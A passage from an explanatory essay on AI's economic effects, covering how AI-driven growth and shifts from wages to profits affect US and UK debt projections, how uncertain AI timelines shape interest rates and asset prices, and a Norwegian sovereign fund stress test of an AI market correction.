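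In the fourth scenario, TFP growth rises by twice as much as in the second and GDP ends up 35% higher than it would otherwise be, but debt falls by the same 49 points. Debt falls no further because of how the government taxes profits. Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of about 10% on new investments that earn just enough to justify their cost, and 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits. The 28% combines the 21% a company pays on its profit with the effective 9% its shareholders then pay on what remains (1 − 0.79 × 0.91 = 0.28). The paper assumes an equal split between the two kinds of income, which gives 19%, and reduces this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

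That 15% rate is 42% lower than the average rate the same households pay overall. If they received the extra income as a mixture of wages and profits, debt would fall by 94 points rather than 49. The split and the allowance for evasion are guesses, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the 45-point difference is larger than the whole improvement in the first scenario. A budget office that models AI's effect on growth but not the kind of income it produces therefore leaves out about half of the problem.

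### Why faster growth may not repair a budget

Many politicians expect economic growth to solve the debt problem by increasing tax revenue. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes this expectation as a significant part of the Trump administration's calculations. The administration assumes growth of 3% a year and projects that the deficit will halve over ten years.

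Higher tax receipts reduce debt less than it might seem because the economy grows along with them. In the first scenario of Dynan and colleagues, only 2 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on the existing debt, and the other 30 come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy.

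Some of that restraint is already in the law. An American's starting pension depends on past wages, so starting pensions rise with productivity, but after retirement each pension rises only with prices. Retirees would therefore fall steadily further behind workers during an AI boom. Some of the restraint also comes from the projection's methods. The spending that Congress approves each year, on things like defence, roads and research, falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056 in this scenario.

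History gives little reason to expect that, because such spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for sixty years, or for thirty in the case of defence. When private incomes rise, voters tend to want better schools and hospitals, and the government has to compete with private employers for nurses and engineers. If federal spending kept pace with GDP throughout, most of the 30-point improvement would disappear and debt would end at around 166% of GDP rather than 136%. That is an extreme case, because Congress would have to make pensions more generous, but Dynan and colleagues are right to call the improvement partly illusory.

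UK projections show a similar pattern over fifty years. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that makes the UK's official budget forecasts, projects that debt will rise from 95% of GDP in 2030-31 to about 300% in 2075-76 on current policy, mainly because of health care and state pensions for an ageing population. In a higher-productivity scenario, based partly on a larger effect from AI, total factor productivity grows by 1.3% a year rather than 1%, and debt reaches only 180% of GDP.

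That result depends on governments keeping much of public spending no higher in real terms than in the baseline, while pensions, welfare and public-sector pay rise with earnings. If total non-interest spending is the same share of GDP as in the baseline, debt ends only slightly below 300%. The office thinks the 180% figure is probably an upper bound on the benefit. Outside periods of shock, British governments have kept non-interest spending at around 35% to 45% of GDP since the war, even when growth was fast.

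The sector in which AI raises productivity may therefore matter as much as the size of the increase. The office assumes that health costs will keep rising faster than age and income can explain, largely because productivity grows more slowly in health care than elsewhere. If better technology or tighter cost control removed these extra pressures, debt would reach about 190% of GDP. That is nearly as low as in the higher-productivity scenario, and it doesn't require the rest of the economy to grow any faster. A treasury hoping that AI will help its budget should probably pay more attention to productivity in hospitals than in software companies.

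The British tax system has the same weakness as the American one. In an illustrative scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility, AI halves the share of GDP paid as wages and salaries, from 40% in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76, while total GDP stays the same. The average tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits reduces annual tax revenue by about 3.8% of GDP by 2075-76 (20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8).

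The scenario's fall in wages is deliberately large, at the upper end of what other economists have explored. But the scenario also optimistically assumes that existing British taxes capture the extra profits. The UK could tax far less of them if they arose abroad, as they do in the Transformation Economy scenario.

The office models faster growth and lower wages separately, although AI could well cause both. The higher-productivity scenario improves the budget balance before interest by about 5% of GDP in 2075-76, but the tax lost through lower wages would cancel roughly three-quarters of that. If public spending also kept its share of GDP, the public finances would almost certainly end up worse than in the baseline, even though the country would be richer.

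Governments could respond by taxing profits more heavily, although capital can move abroad and higher taxes discourage some investment. They could also buy shares to receive part of the profits directly. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases, which would be useful practice but only a small hedge. If a British public fund earned an assumed 4% a year after inflation, it would need assets worth 95% of GDP to replace the lost 3.8%. That is about as much as the government's debt, and borrowing to buy that many shares would risk very large losses if the stock market fell.

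Interest rates are the remaining difficulty. Each year, debt as a share of GDP changes by roughly:

**(interest rate − growth rate) × existing debt + deficit before interest**

Suppose a hypothetical country's debt equals its GDP, its budget is balanced before interest, and its interest and growth rates are both 4%, including inflation. Its debt stays at 100% of GDP. If AI raises growth to 4.5% and the interest rate stays the same, debt falls by about half a point of GDP a year. If the interest rate also rises to 4.5%, debt stops falling relative to GDP once the government has refinanced its old debt at the new rate. If the interest rate rose before growth did, debt would rise relative to GDP for a while.

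Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO's rule that interest rates rise with TFP growth. Without that rise, debt in their first scenario would be lower by another 12 percentage points of GDP. The Office for Budget Responsibility instead assumes that faster productivity growth leaves rates unchanged, which is a second reason to regard its 180% figure as optimistic.

### Why governments still use one baseline

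Governments that write several AI scenarios still base their budgets on a single baseline, in which AI plays only a small part. The CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to business TFP growth until 2036, and it hasn't said publicly what it assumes after that. CBO (2026) expects generative AI adoption to support productivity in 2027 and 2028, but it also expects several factors, including slower labour force growth, to offset this, leaving economic growth at 1.8% a year.

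In *Forecasting productivity* (2025), the Office for Budget Responsibility's central estimate is that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade, within a range from less than 0.1 to 0.8. It repeated these figures in July 2026. Its fifty-year baseline also includes a growing effect from AI, but keeps the shares of wages and profits in GDP roughly at their 2030-31 levels.

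The office has good reasons for using a baseline. Its task is to find out whether current policy is sustainable, so it holds policy constant and calculates the result. It doesn't expect debt to reach 300% of GDP, because it thinks a future government would almost certainly act first. The baseline is therefore closer to a stress test of current law than to a forecast. Legislators also need a common baseline to compare the cost of different proposals, because a tax cut costed in a boom will look cheaper than the same tax cut costed in a slump.

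An independent baseline also stops ministers from choosing whichever AI scenario suits them, such as an optimistic one when they want to borrow more. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* contrasts the CBO's growth forecast of 1.8% a year through 2036 with the administration's 3.0%. After ten years, the economy would be about 12% larger at the administration's rate than at the CBO's. Lawder and Cowan report that the CBO's small estimate of AI's effect also undercuts the administration's case for lower interest rates.

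The Office for Budget Responsibility warns in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) that its central forecast deserves only limited confidence because shocks inevitably push results away from it. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October budget, tests the five-year forecast against an alternative economic scenario.

Their case is weaker on what goes into the baseline and the tests. The Office for Budget Responsibility assumes the wage share will stay stable because it has been stable for forty years, a period that includes the spread of computers and the internet. It accepts that AI would have to be quite different from earlier technologies to change that. But AI that can do a growing share of office work by itself is different in this respect, and its abilities have improved greatly since the November 2025 estimates. The central figure of 0.2 points now looks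 low, though the evidence for any particular replacement is still poor.

The CBO's published tests are also too mild to show what AI could do. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four scenarios that would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027–2036. Even the largest increase is only 1.6% of the projected $24.4 trillion total. Both offices should publish at least one AI scenario that changes growth, wages, unemployment and interest rates together, because separate tests miss the case in which the economy booms while the tax base shrinks.

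A government would still need a baseline, and its finance minister would still have to decide how much to rely on AI. British figures allow a rough comparison. To keep debt at 95% of GDP in 2075-76, the government would have to improve its budget balance, excluding interest payments, by 3.8% of GDP from 2031-32 and maintain that improvement. The required improvement would fall to 1.8% with higher productivity and restrained spending, and rise to 8.6% if productivity growth were as weak as it has been since the financial crisis.

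Waiting for AI to raise productivity risks far more regret than tightening early. A minister who tightens by 3.8% of GDP and then gets the productivity boom has tightened by 2 points more than necessary, and can cut taxes later. If the minister instead waits until 2052-53 and ends up on the baseline path, the government has to tighten by about 8% of GDP at once, almost as much as the health departments spend.

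However, if AI makes people in 2060 much richer than people today, it seems unfair to raise taxes now for their benefit, and a government could reasonably leave them more of the debt. Dynan and colleagues consider this argument and conclude that it gives no clear guidance on whether deficits should be larger or smaller, partly because private saving would also change. The argument also depends on a future government being able to tax the new wealth. If most of the gains are lightly taxed or foreign profits, people in 2060 could be much richer on average while their government struggles to pay interest on its debt.

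## Pricing assets when the date of AI's effects is unknown

Investors largely determine how much interest a government pays and what a pension fund could get for its shares. Both depend on when AI changes the economy and by how much. At an interest rate of 8%, $100 received in 2029 is worth about three times as much today as $100 received in 2043. Two investors who agree about what AI will achieve, but not about when, can therefore disagree about what to pay for a share.

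### Present value and the dividend formula

The present value of a future payment is the amount that would grow into it if invested today. At 8% a year with continuous compounding, a promise of $100 in ten years has a present value of about $44.90, or 100 × e^(−0.08 × 10), where e is about 2.718. The 8% is the discount rate, the return that investors require for waiting and for taking risk.

A share pays dividends for as long as the company survives. If next year's dividend is D, dividends grow at a rate g and investors discount at a rate r, the present value of all the dividends is:

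D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r), so the sum simplifies to:

**P = D/(r − g)**

The formula works only if r is larger than g. With growth of 18% and a discount rate of 8%, the sum would be infinite. A planner who wants to include explosive growth therefore has to assume that it ends at some point or that the discount rate rises too.

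Faster dividend growth from AI can coincide with lower share prices if the discount rate rises by more than growth does. A hypothetical share that will pay a $4 dividend next year is worth $80 if the discount rate is 8% and dividends grow by 3% a year. If AI raises growth to 4%, the price rises to $100. But if the discount rate also rises by 1 percentage point, the price stays at $80, and if it rises by 2 points, the price falls to about $67.

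### When an uncertain date raises the price

Suppose an asset will pay $100 once, when employers adopt AI widely. If everyone knows this will happen in year 10, the asset is worth $44.90. Now suppose it will happen in either year 3 or year 17, with equal probability. The average date is still year 10, but the asset is now worth $52.20, the average of $78.70 in the early case and $25.70 in the late one.

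The payment with the uncertain date is worth 16% more because each further year of delay reduces its present value by less than the year before. Receiving the money seven years early adds about $34 to its value, while receiving it seven years late removes only about $19. An investor who discounts from a forecast's median date will therefore undervalue an asset like this one.

That result depends on the payment arriving eventually. If there is a 14% chance that it never does, the advantage disappears. In the survey discussed earlier, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree this century that AGI exists. If the asset had the same chance of never paying, it would be worth $41.70, less than a guaranteed payment in year 10.

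Uncertainty about when AI will be adopted can raise an asset's value if the discount rate is the same whether AI arrives early or late, but can lower it if early arrival raises the rate. Consider an asset that pays $10 a year forever from the date of adoption. At a discount rate of 8%, that income is worth $125 on the day it starts. The asset is worth $56 today if the income is certain to start in year 10, and $65 if it is equally likely to start in year 3 or year 17. But suppose a start in year 3 would bring growth fast enough to raise the discount rate to 12% from then on. The income would then be worth only $83 when it started in year 3, and the asset's value today would fall from $65 to $49, which is less than the $56 it is worth with a certain start in year 10.

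Both calculations assume an owner who can wait. In half of the cases, a fund that needs the money by year 10 would have to borrow or sell the asset, possibly at a bad price.

### From growth to interest rates

Discount rates might rise with growth because, as Lane noted, households that expect higher incomes save less. Economists express this in an equation for the real interest rate on safe loans:

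**r = ρ + γg**

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people value the future less simply because it is later. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as they get richer. If γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much.

The equation follows from a trade in which somebody gives up $1 today and receives e^r dollars next year. Impatience multiplies the value of each of those dollars by e^(−ρ), and greater wealth multiplies it by e^(−γg). If the trade made people better off, they would save more and push the interest rate down, and if it made them worse off, they would save less and push it up. The rate settles where e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−γg) = 1, which gives r = ρ + γg.

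With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. This form of the equation leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more as a precaution and so lowers the rate.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in year 10 and stay there. They are pricing a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in year 30.

| Path | Chance | Real rate, years 1–10 | Real rate, years 11–30 | Value today of $100 in year 30 |
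|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 80% | 3% | 3% | $40.66 |
| Growth jumps to 10% | 20% | 3% | 11% | $8.21 |

The average value is $34.17, a yield of about 3.6% a year. A one-in-five chance of the fastest sustained growth in history therefore raises the 30-year yield by only 0.6 points. This is less than the probability-weighted average of the two paths' yields (3% and 8.3%), which is 4.1%, because investors price the bond at its average value, and most of that value comes from the path without the boom.

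The yield also has a ceiling. Even if the bond were certain to be worthless on the second path, its price would fall by only 20% and its yield would rise to 3.7%. Faster growth or a larger γ would not raise the yield above that. A jump after 20 years instead of ten would make little difference, giving a yield of 3.4%.

Inferring the probability of the jump from the yield is even harder. Suppose the 30-year real yield is 3%. If it would also have been 3% without AI, investors give the jump no chance. If it would have been 2.5%, they give it a 17% chance, and if 2%, a 32% chance. Nobody can observe what the yield would have been without AI, and economists' estimates of such things differ by more than a percentage point.

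### What low real rates rule out

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make the best-known attempt to infer an AI timeline from interest rates. They point out that the prospect of either human extinction or fast growth would raise real rates, since people who expect to die soon or become much richer have less reason to save. In their equation for real rates, a 1% annual chance of extinction has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the rate at which people discount the future. Interest rates are therefore a better indicator of AI timelines than share prices, which extinction risk would push down and fast growth might push up.

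When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

In an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the claim was about growth of around 30% a year. In March 2026 the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, which he described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks that yield counts against explosive growth in the next five, ten or perhaps even twenty years. He doesn't think interest rates could show whether investors expect 5% growth rather than 2% or 3%.

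The argument is sound on that reading. If investors were certain that growth would reach 30% in ten years, the equation with the same inputs would give a 30-year real yield of about 22%, and actual yields are nowhere near that. But a fund usually has to judge whether the chance of explosive growth is 2% or 20%, and a difference in yield of about half a point is too small to tell which.

The equation itself may also be wrong for AI. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, growth that consists mostly of new products might not reduce the value people place on an extra dollar in the way the equation assumes.

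Two models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, predict opposite effects on interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, which pushes rates up well before any breakthrough. In his 2026 model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the equity risk premium from 6% to over 20%, while the safe real rate falls to nearly zero. Shareholders receive the gains, while people who buy safe bonds don't benefit and may see their wages lose value. Under the second model, a trustee would be wrong to treat low bond yields as proof that AI will have no major effect.

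### Bond yields around AI model releases

Economists can learn more from changes in yields than from their level if they know when news about AI arrived. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses the release dates of new AI models. US government bonds have no direct connection with AI, so if their yields move when a model comes out, investors have probably changed their expectations for the whole economy. The first version covered 15 releases, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

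The two economists tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because the companies had given outside experts early access.

Yields move for many other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. For ten-year bonds, the probability of a change as large as the real one was less than 1% over a window of 15 days either side of each date, and 4% over 30 days. After they corrected for testing many maturities at once, the probabilities for the whole set were 4% and 13%. The longer window provides only weak evidence on its own.

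They also used Metaculus forecasts to separate good AI news from bad. The platform's expected date of AGI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 faster-progress releases, for which the corrected probabilities were 0.7% and 4%. Dropping any one, two or three of the dates did not change the direction of the result, although some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

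This is the opposite of what the simple equation predicts if good news about AI means faster growth. Taken literally, with γ at 2, the equation implies that each release lowered the annual growth investors expect by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over 30 releases, which would be most of normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors watched three years of rapid AI progress and concluded that the economy would nearly stop growing. They might instead have come to see extinction or limitless abundance as less likely, but the annual chance of such an outcome would have had to fall by 2.9 percentage points, which is just as implausible.

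Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a change in the chance of money becoming worthless could be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both lose all their value if that happened, so a change in that risk alone shouldn't alter the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds with maturities of nine years or longer, though the change was only just statistically significant at the shorter end of that range.

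Other explanations, including Maresca's 2026 model, allow expected growth to rise while yields fall. The economist Ricardo Caballero's explanation is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes US government debt safer. They use the CBO's rules of thumb, in which slower productivity growth costs the government $572 billion in revenue over a decade but reduces its mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and reduce ordinary yields by about 0.7 points.

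The size of the effect supports this explanation. The ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.066 percentage points over three days around the 17 releases that the three economists examined. On their figures, that corresponds to about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth per release, or 0.16 in total, which investors could reasonably have believed. But the explanation depends on Congress neither spending the extra revenue nor cutting taxes, and the history of federal spending described earlier gives little reason to expect that restraint. The cost of insuring against a US government default also hardly changed around the releases, as Andrews and Farboodi point out.

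In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This may be because investors expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed models to concentrate them among shareholders, but there are too few releases to be confident. If good AI news lowers yields, a low yield isn't evidence that investors doubt AI.

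### Why yields rose in 2026

Real yields have nevertheless risen substantially. The ten-year US real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, up 1.06 points from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real yield rose from an average of 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed) to around 3% in August. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that real yields, rather than expected inflation, account for most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September.

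*Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that Jacob Manoukian, an investment strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested investors might be expecting an AI productivity boom. The rise in yields also has several less dramatic explanations, so it does not show that investors now accept short AI timelines.

Bond yields may have risen partly because technology companies need to borrow. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in the whole of 2025, according to Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. AI could raise interest rates this way even if no lender expected unusual economic growth, because lenders may want a higher return for buying so many bonds. Yields may also have risen because the US government was borrowing about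 $1.9 trillion in the year and investors expected central banks to raise interest rates.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for pushing up long-term yields. He argues that if AI had been responsible, yields should have fallen when AI shares fell sharply in early November, but they hardly moved. This test is weaker than he suggests, because yields can also fall in a sell-off when investors rush to buy safe bonds, as they did in October, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). So neither a fall in yields during a sell-off nor the lack of one proves whether AI had raised them.

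The most careful study, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), covers the longer rise since 2020, in which estimates of the natural rate of interest have gone up by about 1 percentage point. Over the three-day windows around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and monetary policy meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle. Investors may absorb AI news gradually, in which case the three-day windows would miss much of its effect.

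A planner choosing real rates for an AI scenario should therefore not treat the current yield as the "no AI" figure or attribute the whole recent rise to AI. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compares the present with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years. He thinks real rates are still too low for a repeat of that boom. The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may reduce the natural rate over the medium term, even if it raises growth later. Both views are reasonable, so a fund would want to test one rate above today's and one below it.

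### Why traders might not correct the price

Prices reveal what investors expect only if people who expect something different can trade on it. For AI, there are good reasons to doubt that they can, although some are weaker than they first appear.

Perhaps few traders have thought seriously about transformative AI. In February 2026 a widely read essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers and destroying consumer spending. Share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But the essay was a story rather than new data, so the episode could equally mean that many investors hadn't looked ahead until then. Still, bond yields have reacted to model releases, which suggests that at least some bond traders are paying attention.

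A bigger difficulty is holding a bet for long enough. Suppose a trader expects AI to raise real rates and sells borrowed 30-year inflation-linked bonds, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. If the yield first falls by half a percentage point, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in year 30 rises by 16%. A trader who had put up $10 for every $100 of bonds would lose all of it, even if the view later proved right. An investment manager whose clients review performance every year has a similar problem. Long-horizon funds are better able to wait, but most of their trustees would struggle to justify a large bet on a date that experts can't agree on.

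A correct bet on AI's effects may also earn a trader little of value. The winnings are worthless if AI kills everyone, and less useful if it makes goods so abundant that extra money buys little that people want. The trader gains most if interest rates rise years before either outcome. Someone who bet on higher real yields at the end of 2025 has done well, but possibly because of government deficits rather than AI.

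These problems limit how much a trader will stake on AI, but they don't show that the price is too high or too low. Someone who expects AI to disappoint also has to survive years of losses first. Chow and colleagues offer a choice between long timelines and an inefficient market. A third possibility, therefore, is that prices contain little information about a distant and uncertain date.

### Who receives the profits

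Investors who prefer shares to bonds may also find that the gains from AI don't reach the companies whose shares they can buy. Competition can force firms that use AI to pass most of their savings to customers, as in the earlier example of payroll firms. Chip makers, electricity suppliers, landowners and governments will take part of what remains. Owners of private companies can take another large part. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, by Halperin's account, while the company was not publicly traded.

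An investor could forecast AI's economic effect perfectly and still misjudge the value of listed shares several-fold, because shareholders may receive only a small part of the gains. In an invented example, AI adds $100 billion a year to an economy's output. Customers receive $60 billion of this through lower prices, unlisted companies keep $15 billion, and listed companies earn $25 billion. If the government takes 28% of listed companies' profits, as in the US estimate described earlier, their shareholders receive $18 billion. If it responds to job losses by raising the rate to 50%, they receive $12.5 billion.

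Andrews and Farboodi's results for shares are consistent with this, as neither the S&P 500 nor the chip maker Nvidia moved in a clearly unusual way around the model releases, whether the news was good or bad. A better model from one company hurts its rivals, and more efficient AI could reduce or increase demand for chips. Changes in discount rates may also offset changes in expected profits.

Investors might want to own AI shares even if they consider them expensive. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen explores the idea that such shares could insure people against harm from AI. A lawyer who expects to lose her income to AI would value shares that rise if that happens. If enough people buy for this reason, they could push up share prices even though they don't expect especially high returns.

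### Technological revolutions and bubbles

Railway shares in the nineteenth century and internet shares in the late 1990s rose enormously and then collapsed, even though both technologies changed the economy. People usually call these episodes bubbles, meaning that buyers paid more than any sensible profit forecast could justify because they hoped to resell at an even higher price.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi show that the same rise and fall can happen when every investor is rational. In their model, a new technology starts on a small scale and nobody knows how productive it will be. Good news about its productivity makes the economy more likely to adopt it everywhere. Innovative firms' stock prices first rise and later fall, for two reasons that the dividend formula can illustrate.

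Suppose a hypothetical AI company will pay a dividend of $2 next year, and investors discount at 8%. Its dividends will then grow forever at either 1% or 5% a year, with equal probability. The share is worth $28.60 in the first case and $66.70 in the second, so its price is the average, $47.60. If growth were certain to be 3%, the price would be only $40. Uncertainty raises the price because 5% growth adds more to the share's value than 1% growth takes away, as also happens with uncertain dates.

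Now suppose investors learn that growth will be 5%. At the old discount rate, the price would rise to $66.70, but by this time the whole economy is coming to depend on the technology. While the technology was small, its failure would have cost investors little, and they could offset the loss with other holdings. Once everyone's income depends on it, a disappointment would hurt those other holdings too, so investors require a higher return for bearing the risk. If the discount rate rises to 11%, the share is worth $33.30, which is 30% less than before the news, even though the technology has succeeded.

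Investors couldn't have profited by predicting this fall, because they didn't know beforehand whether the technology would stay small. The pattern looks obvious in hindsight partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American data on railways from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005. They expect the largest swings for technologies that are highly uncertain and quickly adopted, which describes AI well.

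Their model shows that a boom followed by a crash isn't enough to prove a bubble, but it doesn't show that today's AI shares are worth their price. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that anyone who says AI is in a bubble needs a model of what the shares should be worth. Such a model is very sensitive to its inputs. At a discount rate of 8%, a share that pays $1 is worth $50 if dividends grow by 6% a year and $100 if they grow by 7%. Two analysts whose growth forecasts differ by one percentage point can therefore disagree about whether the same price is a bubble.

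Critics can make a stronger case from investment figures. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. That would equal about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years.

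Subtracting the $155 billion of 2022 as ordinary spending leaves $600 billion for 2026. As a rough estimate, if the equipment lasts five years and investors want an 8% return, that $600 billion has to earn about $150 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. Equipment bought in 2027 will have to earn its own return on top of that. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of more than $100 billion by July 2026, but they have many costs to pay from it. The comparison is incomplete because the five large firms also earn money from AI through advertising, software and selling computing to other customers. Still, AI revenue has to keep growing very fast for several more years, as it has so far.

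Wachter and Wachter start from the investment that companies plan to make in AI and assume that these companies expect at least to break even. They calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify that investment. Their model adds a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further jumps in productivity follow. Expected long-run growth in the model is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the future is so uncertain that investors still want safe assets. The premium on shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

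The interest rate result is a useful warning against reading too much into bond yields. The growth figures are less convincing as a reply to people who see a bubble, because they depend on the assumption that the companies are investing sensibly. If managers are overspending because they fear falling behind rivals, the method will wrongly indicate a productivity boom.

Rising real yields could also expose a bubble, if there is one. Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights, whom Robertson quotes, expects yields to keep rising until they choke off the borrowing that has driven them up. Higher yields would affect technology companies that borrow to build data centres sooner than those that pay for them from their own profits.

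The date of AI's effects matters far more for this equipment than for the asset that paid $100 whenever adoption came. Suppose the $600 billion of equipment bought in 2026 would earn $150 billion a year for the next five years before wearing out, but customers arrive three years late. The owners then collect only the last two years of income, worth about $210 billion today. They lose nearly two-thirds of their money even though the technology works and customers eventually buy it.

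## Calculating what an AI scenario would do to a fund

Nearly all pension funds own shares in the companies that build data centres, though few own the data centres themselves. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has published the most detailed estimate of how much such an investor would lose if AI proved disappointing. Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that manages the fund, calculated that an "AI correction" would reduce the fund's value at the end of 2025 by 35%. A smaller fund could use the same method but would need to choose its interest rate assumptions carefully.

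### From a story to a loss in kroner

According to *Stress testing*, Norges Bank Investment Management starts with a long list of events that could do the portfolio great harm and chooses a few based on both probability and severity. This excludes catastrophes it considers extremely unlikely and likely events that would cost the fund little. For the end of 2025 it chose four: the AI correction, a world split into economic blocs, a regional government debt crisis, and extreme weather that ruins harvests. It publishes no probabilities for them. It kept AI on the list because the underlying risk remained after investors briefly sold AI shares early in 2025 and prices recovered.

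They then describe briefly how each scenario unfolds. In the AI correction, companies' heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity, so investors expect less growth and demand a higher return for holding shares, and share prices fall. The fall spreads beyond AI companies because shareholders who have lost money spend less and funding becomes harder to get. Central banks respond by cutting short-term interest rates.

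The managers turn the story into prices by changing five figures that drive returns: dividend growth, the equity risk premium, expected inflation, real interest rates and the term premium. The term premium is the extra yield investors want for holding a long-term bond instead of a series of short-term ones. The managers base the changes on past episodes, models and other evidence, and try to keep them consistent with one another. They give the direction of the main changes but not their size, so outsiders can't check this step. The figures below are invented, but they produce almost the same falls and gains as the Norwegian scenario.

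| | Before | After the AI correction |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Expected inflation | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Term premium | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Bond yield** (sum of the above) | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Equity risk premium | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| **Return required on shares** | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Dividend growth | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| **Required return minus growth** | 3.0% | 6.4% |

The dividend formula gives a share's price as next year's dividend divided by the figure in the last row. That figure more than doubles, so the price falls by 53%. The effect on bonds depends on their duration, which measures how much their price changes when interest rates change. A bond with a duration of 7 gains about 7% when its yield falls by one percentage point. Here the yield falls by 1.4 points, so the bond gains about 10%.

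The loss on shares is so large because the changes are permanent. If only dividend growth changed, falling from 5% to 3% forever, shares would lose 40%. If growth fell to 3% for five years and then recovered, they would lose only about 8%, and if it took ten years to recover, about 15%. Much of the disagreement over AI timelines concerns delays of roughly that length. A broad share portfolio could therefore survive late AI fairly well, as long as investors still believed the gains would come. In a crash, many investors would stop believing this, at least for a while, and the equity risk premium would jump.

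In the last step, the managers estimate how sensitive each type of asset is to the five drivers, work out its price in the scenario and compare that with the current market price. Applied to the fund's holdings, the AI correction gives these results:

| Holdings at the end of 2025 | Value (billion kroner) | Change | Gain or loss (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
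| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Real assets (property and infrastructure) | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| **Total** | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The total value is slightly less than the sum of the three rows because it also includes cash and currency positions.

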